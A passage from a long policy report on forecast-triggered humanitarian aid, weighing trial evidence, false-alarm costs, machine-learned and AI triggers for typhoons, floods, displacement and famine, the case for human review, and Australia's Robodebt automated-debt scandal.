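In Nepal, the trigger fired before the flood, but payments began only after the flood had peaked. WFP's *Impact of Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2025) puts the trigger three days before severe flooding, while Christian and colleagues date it to 8 October, one day before the peak. Payments began on 11 October through remittance agents, who hand over cash in person. Half the early group had received their money within six days of the peak. The trial is therefore good evidence for fast relief, but only weak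 evidence for acting before a flood.

In the first survey, households in the early group in Nepal scored about 6% higher on a measure of how varied and nutritious their diets were. They were also less likely to borrow food or resort to foods they liked less, and their life satisfaction was somewhat higher. WFP also reports better mental health, but in Nepal alone the improvement in the combined score for anxiety and depression was small enough to be due to chance. It is statistically significant only when the researchers pool data from both countries.

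In Bangladesh, where cash did arrive before the peak, the same diet score did not clearly improve. The early group skipped fewer meals, rationed food less in other ways, saved about $3 more and borrowed about $9 less. The transfer was less than half the size of Nepal's, which may explain the weaker result on diet.

The differences mostly disappeared once the later groups had been paid. By the last survey, the early group in Bangladesh was still rationing food slightly less, but the researchers found no other clear advantage on the main measures in either country. They also found no lasting effect on savings, earnings or migration. WFP reports benefits to farming in Nepal, but only among the households the flood hit hardest.

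Christian and colleagues interpret this as a pure gain, because the early group was better off for several weeks and no worse off later. The first survey compared people who had money with people who were still waiting for it, so some advantage was almost inevitable. The second survey is a better test. If early payment had merely shifted the benefit forward, the people paid more recently should have been ahead by then, but they were not. A third group in Bangladesh, which had still received nothing at that point, was doing worse than the early group, so the benefit of the early cash had not worn off.

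Acting early helped families modestly, letting them eat better and worry less for some weeks when food was short and worry was high. Neither trial found that it left them permanently better off.

In a randomised experiment in north-east Nigeria, Balana and colleagues (2023) compared cash given before a flood with cash given after it. *Evaluation of GFFO funding on Anticipatory Action* (Gaus, Steets and Kröner, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people take more preventive steps when money comes early. This agrees with the 2020 result from Bangladesh. The most obvious objection to the Bangladesh study is that people with working accounts were different to begin with, and that objection doesn't apply to the Nigerian experiment because it was randomised.

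Smaller comparisons are less dependable. The Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* describes a Bangladeshi survey in which 44% of people who received early cash had to borrow after the flood, compared with 56% of those who received none. But 97% of the recipients' households lost working time to the flood, compared with 86% of the others. Cash is unlikely to have stopped people from working, so the flood probably hit the recipients harder. If so, the comparison of borrowing is unreliable too.

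### What Germany's evaluators found

Germany has been one of the main donors to this work, and in 2025 its foreign office commissioned the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, to evaluate the aid it had funded. Gaus and colleagues reviewed documents, interviewed experts, analysed efficiency and visited Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. They concluded that the aid was highly effective and recommended that Germany raise its funding target from 5% of its humanitarian budget to more than 10%.

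The evaluators' case studies contain the most useful evidence. In Kenya, agencies repaired water systems before a drought. In Ethiopia, they vaccinated livestock, and more animals survived. Both measures are useful even if no drought comes. The evaluators also found benefits where activations came late or the hazard struck outside the forecast location, and identified no harmful effects.

The survey in the same evaluation provides much weaker support. Of 38 respondents who compared anticipatory action with traditional aid, nearly 70% called it "much more effective" and another 26% "somewhat more effective". Nobody rated it equal or worse. All 38 had received German money for anticipatory action. They know the work well, but they also have reason to want the funding to continue. Such a group would probably be nearly unanimous whether or not the programmes worked.

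The evaluators were more cautious about cost. They accepted that early action is generally cheaper than late relief, but found that the saving depends on the size of the activations, the set-up costs and whether agencies reuse their plans. Several German-funded projects could have been more efficient. The evaluators advised the foreign office to ask its partners for more detailed accounts, including unit costs, which suggests that it had too little of this information.

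### Putting false alarms and set-up costs into the sum

Most studies measure either the impact of the aid or the accuracy of the forecasts. The studies in Bangladesh and Nepal all cover floods that happened, so none of them measures the effect of the money after a false alarm. None compares the value of the benefits with the full cost of running the scheme either.

| Source | What it compares | False alarms | Set-up costs |
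|---|---|---|---|
| Pople and colleagues | Early cash with no cash from the scheme | Discussed, not measured | Not included |
| Christian and colleagues | Early cash with the same cash later | Left for future research | Not included |
| Gaus and colleagues | Early action with traditional relief | Some wrong locations in case studies | Identified as important |
| OCHA's dashboard | Early spending with traditional relief in one drought | None, since the drought came | Not specified |
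| Labeille and Kirby | One season without a trigger | None, since nothing was paid | About $112,000 |

The Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* summarises two reviews of the wider literature, by WFP and Start Network. It reports that early action often returned 1.5 to 2 times as much as relief after a shock, but that researchers calculated returns so differently that the figures are hard to compare. In the AA MEAL Practitioners Group's *Pitfalls in generating evidence for AA and what to do about them* (2024), evaluation specialists from within the field warn that some cost-benefit studies rest on unclear or overly optimistic assumptions. Start Network's review found no study that followed households for more than six months, although the last survey in Nepal came more than seven months after the flood.

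A simple calculation shows how much false alarms can matter. Suppose an agency can either pay on a forecast or wait and pay only people whom a flood has hit. A dollar of late relief does 1 unit of good, a dollar that arrives before a real flood does b units, and a dollar paid on a false alarm does n units. If p is the share of early dollars that reach people who are then flooded, paying early does more good on average when p × b + (1 − p) × n is greater than 1, or equivalently when p is greater than (1 − n)/(b − n).

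Set-up costs raise the threshold further. If readiness adds s dollars to every dollar delivered, p must exceed (1 + s − n)/(b − n). The table applies this formula to the 30% benefit OCHA estimated for southern Africa and to the returns of 1.5 and 2 in the reviews. It treats all three as the value of early aid when the hazard comes, before readiness costs.

| Good done by an early dollar, compared with a late one | Required p if false-alarm money is useless | Required p if false-alarm money does half as much good as late relief | The same, with set-up costs of 20 cents per dollar |
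|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 77% | 63% | 88% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 times | 50% | 33% | 47% |

Three of the Red Cross's five activations (60%) were hits. That share would be high enough in some of these cases and too low in others, and its interval of 15% to 95% covers every number in the table. We therefore can't yet tell whether those protocols did more good than waiting would have.

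These requirements are stricter than the cost-loss rule's because the alternative to acting early is late relief rather than no action. Where late relief is unlikely to come, as in Somalia during the first half of 2011, the required share falls sharply. A mediocre forecast may therefore still be a good reason for an agency to pay in a neglected crisis, but an agency that could deliver cash within a week of a flood needs a much better forecast.

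The share p also depends on who receives the money when a flood does arrive. In Bangladesh in 2020, 87% of the comparison households had water at or above floor level. The other 13% lived in the threatened area but escaped the worst flooding, although some may have lost crops. If 60% of activations are hits and 87% of the households paid in each hit are badly flooded, only about 52% of the early money reaches the people it was meant for. Relief workers who arrive after the flood can see which houses the water entered. Christian and colleagues could not test this advantage of waiting, because WFP had chosen the recipients in both groups before the flood.

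Set-up costs of 20 cents per dollar delivered are optimistic for a small scheme. If the Turkana team had paid each household $115, as in Nepal, one activation would have delivered about $150,000, and the $112,000 spent on preparation would have added 75 cents to every dollar. To reduce this to 20 cents, the organisation would have needed to use the same preparation for nearly four activations or nearly four times as many households. Donors who want to test the idea with small pilots in many places are therefore choosing the most expensive way to run it.

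Pople and colleagues make the best case on the other side. The Jamuna is a huge river with decades of investment in forecasting, so forecast errors are rare, and their results would largely hold even if money paid on a false alarm did no good at all. That money does some good, since it goes to very poor people who spend most of it on food. CERF also reported that the 2020 scheme cost half as much to operate as its response the year before. The argument is convincing for the Jamuna, but the researchers say that the benefits shrink as forecasts get worse and that each new scheme needs its own calculation.

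### Whether false alarms cost trust

Agencies often worry that people will stop believing warnings after a few false alarms. The IFRC review lists losing the trust of communities and partners after a false activation as a risk to its protocols, but it did not measure any loss of trust. No study of these schemes appears to have compared how people respond to a second warning when the first was a false alarm and when it was correct. In economic models that subtract a penalty for lost trust, the size of the penalty is therefore an assumption.

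The nearest evidence comes from southern Malawi, where Cyclone Freddy struck in March 2023. Malawi Red Cross Society and Danish Red Cross' *Comparative Study in the Early Warnings and Early Actions* (2024) compared areas that had taken part in earlier anticipatory programmes with areas that had not. People in the programme areas were more likely to receive a warning, believe it and act on it, which suggests that experience of a scheme can build trust. But the study did not test false alarms. The organisations that ran the programmes also ran the study, and they may have chosen areas where people were already more willing to cooperate.

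In one encouraging case, households in Mozambique that had received aid before Storm Chalane, which turned out weaker than forecast, still reinforced their homes when volunteers warned them about the next storm. They had lost nothing by trusting the first warning and had kept the supplies. But a family that leaves its home, sells a cow cheaply or closes a shop because of a forecast bears the loss itself if the forecast is wrong, and may well be slower to act the next time. Evidence from cash transfers is therefore no reason for people planning evacuations to worry less about false alarms.

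Donors may lose confidence sooner than recipients do, because they pay for every false alarm and don't see how poor families use the money. If 40% of a scheme's activations are false alarms and each activation is independent of the others, there is a 16% chance that the first two are both false alarms.

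## Machine-learned models as triggers

A machine-learned model uses rules that a computer has worked out from past examples, instead of rules that people wrote down from physics or experience. In forecast-triggered aid, some of these models now forecast the hazard, such as a storm's path or a river's height. Others predict the harm, such as how many houses a typhoon will destroy or how many people will flee from fighting. In all the schemes below, releasing the money still depends on conditions that people agreed in advance, but the schemes differ in whether anyone must confirm the result before the money moves.

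| Scheme | What the learned model predicts | Condition for acting | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework for Philippine typhoons | Houses destroyed | Predicted damage reaches a regional threshold 72 hours before landfall | Nobody under the written rule, though officials confirmed the 2025 activation |
| Philippine Red Cross | Houses destroyed | Several alternatives, including one that uses only official wind forecasts | Nobody if a threshold is met, but a technical group can also start the plan |
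| Start Ready, Philippines | Houses destroyed | "Very high" predicted severity | A committee in the country |
| GiveDirectly, Nigeria | River flooding | A fifth of a community's area is forecast to flood | Staff, who compare forecasts with local reports |
| UN framework for Nigerian floods | River flooding, alongside a conventional model | River forecasts reach a threshold | Government weather and water agencies |
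| Danish Refugee Council | People displaced by conflict | An unusually large predicted rise | Local people, whose warnings form a second trigger |

### Typhoon damage in the Philippines

The best documented of these models comes from 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, which began work on it in 2016. The Philippine Red Cross adopted it as a trigger in 2019, and the UN followed in 2021. The model combines a forecast of a typhoon's path, wind and rain with data about each municipality, such as its terrain, poverty and housing, to estimate the percentage of houses the storm will destroy. It uses around 40 predictors and was trained on more than 60 past events, according to UNDRR's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*.

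The weather forecast comes from ECMWF, which runs 51 slightly different versions of it. The team at 510 can apply the damage model to each version and count how many lead to damage above a given level, which gives the trigger a probability of that damage.

Under the UN's first framework, CERF would release up to $7.5 million if the model predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes in two regions. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines* describes the payment as automatic once the forecast met the threshold. OCHA's analysts had compared several models and recommended this one partly because it was free, open to inspection and already in use.

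The Emergency Relief Coordinator endorsed the framework in September 2021. That December, Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes and killed hundreds of people, and the trigger did not fire. Rai had strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours before landfall, as Typhoon Goni had in 2020, and the weather forecasts did not show this in time. In 2019 the model had reached the trigger level for Typhoon Phanfone only 12 hours before landfall, too late to do anything useful, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022).

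These failures began in the weather forecast, before the machine-learned model ran. MacLeod and colleagues found that ECMWF predicts a cyclone's position fairly well but its intensity less well. If the forecast understates the wind, a damage model that uses it as input cannot correct the error.

The machine-learned part of a trigger also makes errors. Kooshki Forooshani, van den Homberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones*, tested a variant of the 510 model on typhoons that struck between 2006 and 2020. They trained it on all the storms but one, then used it to predict which municipalities would lose more than 10% of their houses in the remaining storm. It identified 57% of these municipalities, and 40% of those it flagged were false alarms. Their redesigned model identified 66%, and 36% of those it flagged were false alarms.

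Those scores overstate how well the system would work as a trigger, because the researchers used records of each storm's actual path and weather. Three days before landfall, errors in the storm forecast would add to the model's own errors. But a scheme that adds up the damage over a whole region can trigger correctly even when the model has confused one municipality with its neighbour.

Independent reviewers engaged by the Centre for Humanitarian Data asked how much of the decision depended on the model. If all of it did, they wrote, the plan needed to cover what would happen when the model missed a storm. The current rules, in OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), do cover this. They set thresholds for predicted damage in three regions, which should be reached about once in 3.4 years. If the model's predictions reach the thresholds, that is enough to start the aid. If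 they don't, the UN agencies can still release the money up to the moment of landfall, provided the national weather service reports a typhoon with sustained winds of at least 185 km/h and the agencies meet and agree.

### Two typhoons in November 2025

Typhoon Kalmaegi and Super Typhoon Fung-wong, known locally as Uwan, hit the Philippines within days of each other. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* reports that the 510 model met the condition for action for Fung-wong on 6 November, four days before the expected landfall. WFP began sending $73 to each of about 42,000 families that day.

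The families lived in provinces outside the three regions that the UN framework covers. Agencies in the country had agreed that WFP would apply the same trigger there. This was sensible because the forecast covers the whole country, but the thresholds had been set for the three regions, so someone presumably had to judge how much predicted damage was enough to trigger aid.

CERF also released nearly $6 million, within two minutes of officials confirming the activation. The United Nations attributes the release to a forecast, three days before landfall, of winds above 185 km/h, and does not mention the damage model. The published accounts don't make clear whether the wind forecast or the damage model triggered CERF's payment. People running such a scheme need to record which trigger was used if they want to learn whether their model works, because a correct activation based on wind speed is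 not evidence that the damage predictions were right.

The Philippine Red Cross recorded it clearly. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) gives three alternative conditions, each applied 72 hours before landfall:

- The 510 model predicts that at least three municipalities in a province will have 10% of their houses damaged.
- The model gives a high enough probability of destruction across the country, from a 50% chance of losing more than 200,000 houses to an 80% chance of losing more than 50,000.
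- The national weather service forecasts winds above a set speed, which is 185 km/h in some regions and 118 km/h in others.

The designers added the wind condition partly to catch storms that strengthen rapidly. This was the condition Fung-wong met, according to the Philippine Red Cross's *EAP Activation Philippines Typhoon 2025* (2025). The society then chose a partial activation and strengthened the houses of 224 households in areas where it had already done the preparatory work.

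The protocol had not activated for Kalmaegi, the week before Fung-wong. Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people* explains that Kalmaegi's winds were too weak for the trigger and that most of its damage came from rain, floods and landslides. Kalmaegi killed 213 people and Fung-wong 33. Many things affect a death toll, including the evacuation of more than 1.5 million people before Fung-wong. But a protocol based on wind damage to houses will miss a storm that kills mainly through floods and landslides, however well its model predicts that damage.

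Start Ready, Start Network's pooled fund, uses the 510 model with a committee. In October 2024 the model predicted "very high" severity for Tropical Storm Trami, and the fund's members began early action 42 hours before landfall. The fund activated twice for the storm, once before landfall and once after, for a total of £662,600. Start Network's *Start Ready* (2025) describes the committee, made up mainly of local organisations, as the decision-making body in the country. Manila Bulletin's *Anticipatory action saves lives, properties in disasters* (2024) also reports that a local group approves responses based on the system's alerts and triggers. No other financing scheme activated for Trami, so the committee does not seem to have slowed the money too much.

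### AI weather models

If typhoon triggers most need better weather forecasts, the new AI weather models are the obvious candidates. They learn how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next by training on decades of reconstructed weather, and can then produce a forecast in minutes. ECMWF put one of these models, AIFS, into regular service alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and in July added a version that gives probabilities.

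The speed of these models matters because, according to the review of the 510 trigger, its forecasts took several hours to run, and by then their starting conditions were often out of date. Models of this kind usually predict a cyclone's path very well but understate its strongest winds, partly because the reconstructed weather they are trained on is too coarse to show them. Google DeepMind tried to solve this by also training a cyclone model on the records of several thousand real storms. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted it during the 2025 Atlantic season, when it was among the best predictors of storms' paths.

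Haiti's trigger uses that centre's storm track, so AI may already influence the trigger indirectly, through the judgement of the forecasters who draw the track. No aid scheme appears to have published a comparison of its hits, misses and false alarms with and without an AI weather model. A designer who swaps one forecast for another has to test the threshold again, because forecast damage might reach a given level every three years with one model and every two years, or every six, with another.

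In the largest humanitarian use of these models in 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts drew on AIFS and a partly learned model from Google. They served as an early warning and did not release any money. Each farmer decided whether to sow and could ignore a message they distrusted.

### Google's flood forecasts

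Google also forecasts river flow, using a model trained on past weather and river flow. The forecasts cover basins in more than 80 countries. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, has used them since 2023.

GiveDirectly's first attempt to pay people before a flood failed. As Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique for the second time in March 2023, forecasts showed rivers rising to dangerous levels, and the charity sent $225 to each of 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in all. Severe floods did not reach those villages but did reach others nearby that the charity had not enrolled.

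The same forecast for one storm produced a false alarm in one place and a miss in another. Staff had seen that Freddy would probably hit hardest far to the north, but they had registered people in only 22 villages and could not pay anyone else. Their judgement was correct but made no difference, because the preparation had fixed where the money could go. GiveDirectly itself published this account, in more detail than most agencies give about their failures. It also noted that 90% of the recipients had been through a significant flood in the previous year, so the money still went to people who could use it.

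For the 2024 floods in Nigeria's Kogi state, the charity enrolled people over a wider area and changed the trigger. A firm of flood specialists turned Google's river forecasts into maps of where water would spread, and the charity would pay when 20% of a community's area was forecast to flood. Staff checked the forecasts every day and compared them with residents' reports of the water level. According to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), the residents helped catch early floods that the AI alone might have missed.

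All 53 communities flooded, and the flood peaked on 21 October. The charity had already paid $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October. Another 1,400 had to wait for identity checks and got their money three days after the peak.

That result is much better than Mozambique's, but it reflects the choice of place more than the forecast. GiveDirectly had picked some of the most flood-prone wards in one of the most flood-prone parts of West Africa, so a scheme that paid everyone in September might have done as well that year. GiveDirectly calls its approach more precise than the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), but The Xylom reports that Google's own researchers describe the two as comparable. GiveDirectly also reports large falls in hunger after a second, bigger payment, but it had no comparison group, and hunger often falls after a flood recedes. Google's charitable arm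 has paid for much of this work, so the forecaster and the funder are in effect the same company. The International Rescue Committee (2024), for example, announced a $4.6 million grant from the charitable arm for AI-triggered cash in two Nigerian states.

GiveDirectly's condition in Bangladesh is a forecast that more than half of a village will flood, and it planned to check the forecasts against the government's river gauges. An upstream gauge is a useful safeguard because it measures water that has already arrived, so the model's errors don't affect its readings.

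The UN's flood framework on the Benue River also names Google's forecasts as a source, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). However, the forecast that crossed the trigger threshold in September 2025 seems to have come from GloFAS. The World Food Programme cites a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres of water a second at one point on the river within five days. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecasts, Anticipation Hub (2025) reported at the time. The flood came as predicted, according to OCHA's *Nigeria*, the report of a review workshop, so it counts as a hit for the framework. Nobody has published what Google's model alone would have forecast.

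### Forecasting who will flee

Rivers and storms follow physical laws, and instruments record them. Flight from violence is harder to predict because it depends on what armed groups decide and on what frightened families think will happen next. The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, has built the most developed models for predicting it. Kjærum and Madsen, both members of its staff, describe these models in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*.

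Their operational model forecasts the number of displaced people in a district three to four months ahead. It treats this month's number as last month's number plus a weighted sum of current conditions and an error term:

D(this month) = D(last month) + β × conditions + error

The conditions, in both the area and its neighbours, include violent events, kidnappings, food prices, the share of people in the crisis phase of hunger or worse, vegetation health, child mortality and how safe people say they feel. The weights, β, come from past data.

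The team tested it on Burkina Faso by training it only on data available by an earlier date and forecasting the next four months. They did this at seven dates for 45 provinces. The average error was 15%, compared with 21% both for assuming no change and for assuming that the trend of the past two years would continue. For a trigger, the more relevant test was whether the model could predict when displacement would rise by more than 1,200 people.

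| | Rose by more than 1,200 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **The model predicted a larger rise** | 102 | 44 |
| **The model did not** | 53 | 116 |

The model was right 69% of the time. Its false alarm ratio was 30%, and it missed 34% of the large rises. Large rises happened in about half the cases, so the model was clearly better than guessing, which would have been right about half the time. Raising the threshold to 10,000 people makes 90% of its decisions correct, but rises that large are much rarer, so never predicting one would also usually be correct.

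The forecasts were least accurate when displacement grew fastest, which is when an agency would most want them. In the quarter of cases where it grew by more than 35% in three months, the average error rose to 34%. The team found that the model had difficulty with sudden escalation and the onset of displacement. Henningsen, who works for the UN refugee agency, is more optimistic about forecasting conflict itself, but says in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (2025) that it is often unclear which events will make large numbers of people leave.

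The approach has triggered aid at least once. In May 2024 the model forecast that 1,500 people around Akobo, in eastern South Sudan, would flee over the next three months, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan*. The council responded by paying for talks between the communities involved. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* reports that violence fell and that the project saved up to €6.60 for every euro spent.

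The saving assumes the forecast displacement would otherwise have happened. If three alarms in ten are false, as in the Burkina Faso tests, some of the people counted as spared would have stayed home anyway. Talks were still a good response to an uncertain forecast, because they cost little and are worth having even if no attack is coming.

Kjærum and Madsen do not want the model to decide alone. They object that it is hard to trace how the model gets from data to a decision, and that such models handle major crises poorly. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* describes a system with two triggers that the council was expanding by 2026. The model identifies districts where it predicts an unusually large rise. Residents then report signs that often come before violence, such as closed roads, disrupted markets or more armed men in the area. A grant from the Carnegie Corporation's *Danish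 Refugee Council* (2026) project will extend the method to Nigeria and Colombia.

### The Famine Action Mechanism

The most ambitious plan for an AI trigger came from the World Bank. In September 2018 it announced the Famine Action Mechanism with the UN, the Red Cross, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The technology companies were to help build a set of models called Artemis to forecast worsening food crises. Axios' *AI predicts famine to save lives — and productivity* (2018) named South Sudan, Niger, Mali, Chad and Somalia as the test countries.

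From the start, accounts differed on whether the models would trigger aid or provide early warning. Axios reported that funding and intervention plans would be "set in motion when algorithms sound the alarm". The World Bank (2018) said, more cautiously, that the forecasts would help guide decision-makers to respond earlier.

The Monkey Cage's *The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (2018) objected that donors already had warning systems and that the problem was a shortage of money. Somalia in 2011 supports this, since donors had months of warnings and did not pay. The objection is weaker against the trigger version of the system than against the advisory version, because the trigger version was meant to have funding ready in advance.

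There appears to be no public record of the mechanism releasing money in any of the five countries in response to an algorithm's warning. Some of the work survived as research, and World Bank researchers published a statistical model of food crises in 2020. That year the Bank also began offering early finance for food crises in the poorest countries, but people decide on those payments. Nobody seems to have published an explanation of why the original plan faded.

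### Machine forecasts of food crises

The World Bank's 2020 model compared well with the outlooks of FEWS NET analysts, especially many months ahead, where analysts have the least information. In 2023 Ananth Balashankar and colleagues searched 11.2 million news articles for phrases linked to the causes of hunger. They found that adding these phrases to conventional data improved district forecasts up to a year ahead.

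In 2024, a team led by Tim Busker tested a machine-learned model on the Horn of Africa. Eight months ahead, the model did about as well as FEWS NET in areas where people live mainly by herding, and clearly worse in areas where they live by growing crops. Three months ahead, it predicted only about a fifth of the cases in which a herding area entered crisis. Like the analysts' projections, it had a respectable overall score but was poor at predicting the changes that would set off a trigger.

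None of these models is known to release aid money. They could still be useful to a scheme as a second opinion, because they cost little to run every month and keep running when a committee cannot meet. But they need fresh data as much as the analysts do. A model that relied mainly on FEWS NET phases would have been little help in 2025, when those phases stopped arriving.

### What the models have to learn from

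Machine learning works best with many examples of what it has to predict, and disasters provide few. Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues had thousands of rows of data, one for each place and typhoon, but only 39 typhoons. If rows from the same typhoon appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well by picking up details specific to that storm. The researchers therefore also tested on whole typhoons left out of the training data, and the results varied widely from storm to storm. In municipalities that lost more than half their houses, which are the places a trigger is meant to protect, the typical error was about 34 percentage points. The data included too few of these municipalities for the model to learn from.

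More past data helps only if the future resembles the past. The displacement model assumes that the link between violence, hunger and flight is the same everywhere and at all times. This assumption lets the model learn from scattered records, but a new armed group, a closed border or a change of tactics can suddenly make it false. Storm models become outdated more slowly, as housing and the climate change.

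The records are also uncertain. Where a municipality had no figure for typhoon damage, the developers entered zero if wind and rain had been light and otherwise discarded the row. The same number often recurs month after month in the displacement data, and Kjærum and Madsen suspect that officials had copied the old figure without counting again. They built the model to allow for this but could test it only against the official numbers.

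Hunger has the worst labels of the three. A food-crisis model usually learns from phases assigned by FEWS NET or the IPC, which are human judgements. If committees tend to place areas just below the 20% line for phase 3, as Lentz and her colleagues found, a model trained on the committees' classifications will learn to do the same and will score well for doing so. If officials have kept famine out of the published tables, the model will learn that famine does not happen in those places. It would look objective and pass every test that used those tables as the truth.

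Aid also distorts the labels. Where relief has prevented a famine, a model may learn from the record that the conditions preceding the relief were harmless. Analysts can find out that aid arrived and allow for it, but a model can do so only if it has good district-level figures on aid, which are scarce.

### Language models as forecasters

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, might avoid some of these limits. They can read today's news, price reports and ceasefire terms and reason about them much as an analyst does, so they don't need thousands of past famines from one country to learn from.

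Machine-learned models have quickly become good forecasters. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, has models and people predict events that have not yet happened. Their score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored about 0.10, and a group of superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate predictions, scored about 0.08. The institute's trend line projected that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, and today's models are considerably stronger than the ones it had tested.

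A trigger needs accurate probabilities near one threshold, for one kind of rare event, in places that get little news coverage. A good average score over hundreds of questions about elections, prices and wars does not show that a model can provide them. A model with such a score could still give 30% for Somali districts where the true figure is 10%. With the costs in the earlier worked example, that error alone would make the scheme waste money instead of saving it.

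No humanitarian scheme appears to use a general-purpose language model as its trigger, and no published study seems to have tested one against a scheme's threshold. The usual way to test a trigger is to run it on past seasons, which works badly for a language model because it has probably read about events such as the 2011 famine and Typhoon Rai. Asking it to "forecast" them tests its memory. Only events after its training ended are a fair test, and the model will be long out of date before a drought trigger has been through enough seasons to judge.

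## Does the aid record support decisions without human review?

Agencies could let more of their forecasting models release money with nobody checking the decision first. The argument for doing so makes four claims:

- Delay costs lives, and human review takes time.
- Donors ignore warnings, and governments suppress them.
- A fixed rule treats the same evidence in the same way every time.
- Wrong decisions are affordable, because the correct ones save more on average than the wrong ones cost.

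If all four are true, a reviewer mostly adds delay and politics. The aid record supports some of the four better than others. Fewer of its decisions were made without review than the speed of the payments suggests. Officials had confirmed the activation before CERF's two-minute payment for Typhoon Fung-wong, and probably before its 13-minute payment for Cyclone Jude. Those payments show how fast people can decide when the plan and the money are ready, but they don't show that human decisions are unnecessary.

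### Testing the four claims

Aid for Somalia's 2011 famine came months late, partly because nobody had set money aside, and people died as a result of the delay. Once money is in place, human review usually takes hours. Start Ready's committee in the Philippines still started early action 42 hours before Tropical Storm Trami made landfall.

When there are only days to act, a delay of hours can matter. In the earlier worked example, acting cost $1 million and prevented $4 million of losses, and the trigger produced seven hits and four false alarms. A reviewer who cancelled two of the false alarms would save $2 million. But if waiting for the review made the aid 10% less effective, the seven hits would prevent $2.8 million less in losses. Cancelling one hit by mistake would lose $3 million, even if the review caused no delay. A seasonal drought forecast leaves weeks or months to act, so a day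 of review does almost no harm and the same reviewer could be well worth having.

The claim about politics is also true, but it only partly supports automatic release. A trigger can release aid without waiting for hesitant donors, but governments that control its data can still influence the release. Independent reviewers can also correct errors that a rule would act on, as the Famine Review Committee did with FEWS NET's 2024 analysis of northern Gaza. Protecting this kind of review from politics is more important than replacing it.

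Fixed rules are more consistent than committees. Thompson and Gibbins write that committee members may use information inconsistently, react slowly and share the biases of any group. But a consistent rule also repeats its errors. In 2021, one faulty rainfall dataset hid droughts in four West African countries. Committees can also act when no forecast is good enough to write into a rule. For example, the Start Fund's members have paid for action ahead of an expected disease outbreak in Madagascar and an expected surge in border crossings in Costa Rica.

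The claim that these schemes can tolerate errors has the least evidence behind it, although the principle is sound. Thompson and Gibbins argue that false alarms are an inherent part of a working scheme, and that the term "false alarm" wrongly suggests a fault. But the only public tally, three hits in five activations, is too small to show whether a scheme is beneficial overall, and even one that is does not help families hit by a flood that its trigger missed.

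### What is unusual about an aid payment

Several features of forecast-triggered aid limit the harm from a wrong activation. The action gives people something, so a household that receives cash before a flood that never comes keeps the cash. The plan caps the sum, so a broken data feed can trigger the release of only one allocation. People review the trigger, the activities and the budget in advance. Activations are rare enough for staff to examine every one afterwards.

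These protections have limits. Money sent to the wrong place can't be used in the right one, as GiveDirectly found in Mozambique. Because activations are rare, people have time to examine each one, but a mediocre trigger can also go unnoticed for decades. And some actions, such as evacuation, cost the recipients money or work even when the aid is free.

The most serious limit is that these protections apply only when the trigger fires. When it wrongly fails to fire, people get nothing, and usually nobody tells them that a decision has gone against them. Malawian farmers had never heard of the drought policy that failed to pay in 2016. The model's error affected them much as a wrongly refused benefit would, except that a refused applicant normally gets a letter and a right of appeal.

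### Automated decisions that took money away

Governments have automated decisions with almost none of these protections. In three well-documented cases, the governments of Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used computers to find people they believed they had overpaid.

#### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income people reported while on benefits with their tax records, and sent debt notices where the two seemed to conflict. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often covered a whole year, so the system spread the annual figure evenly across fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income and to owe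 money.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the figures staff worked out by hand. That figure includes differences of any size, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing. Also in 2014, a government lawyer advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

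People who challenged their debts exposed the error again. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was not enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. Officials also misled the Ombudsman investigating the scheme. The practice ended only after a Federal Court ruling in 2019. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

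Robodebt did not use a learned model. The Royal Commission described its automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The fault lay with the averaging rule and the officials who defended it, but the Commission also called the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did" (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Before Robodebt, staff had seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested that the income had been regular. Caseworkers would have caught many of the errors if they had been free to ask for payslips, but very few if they had been ordered to apply the average.

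#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

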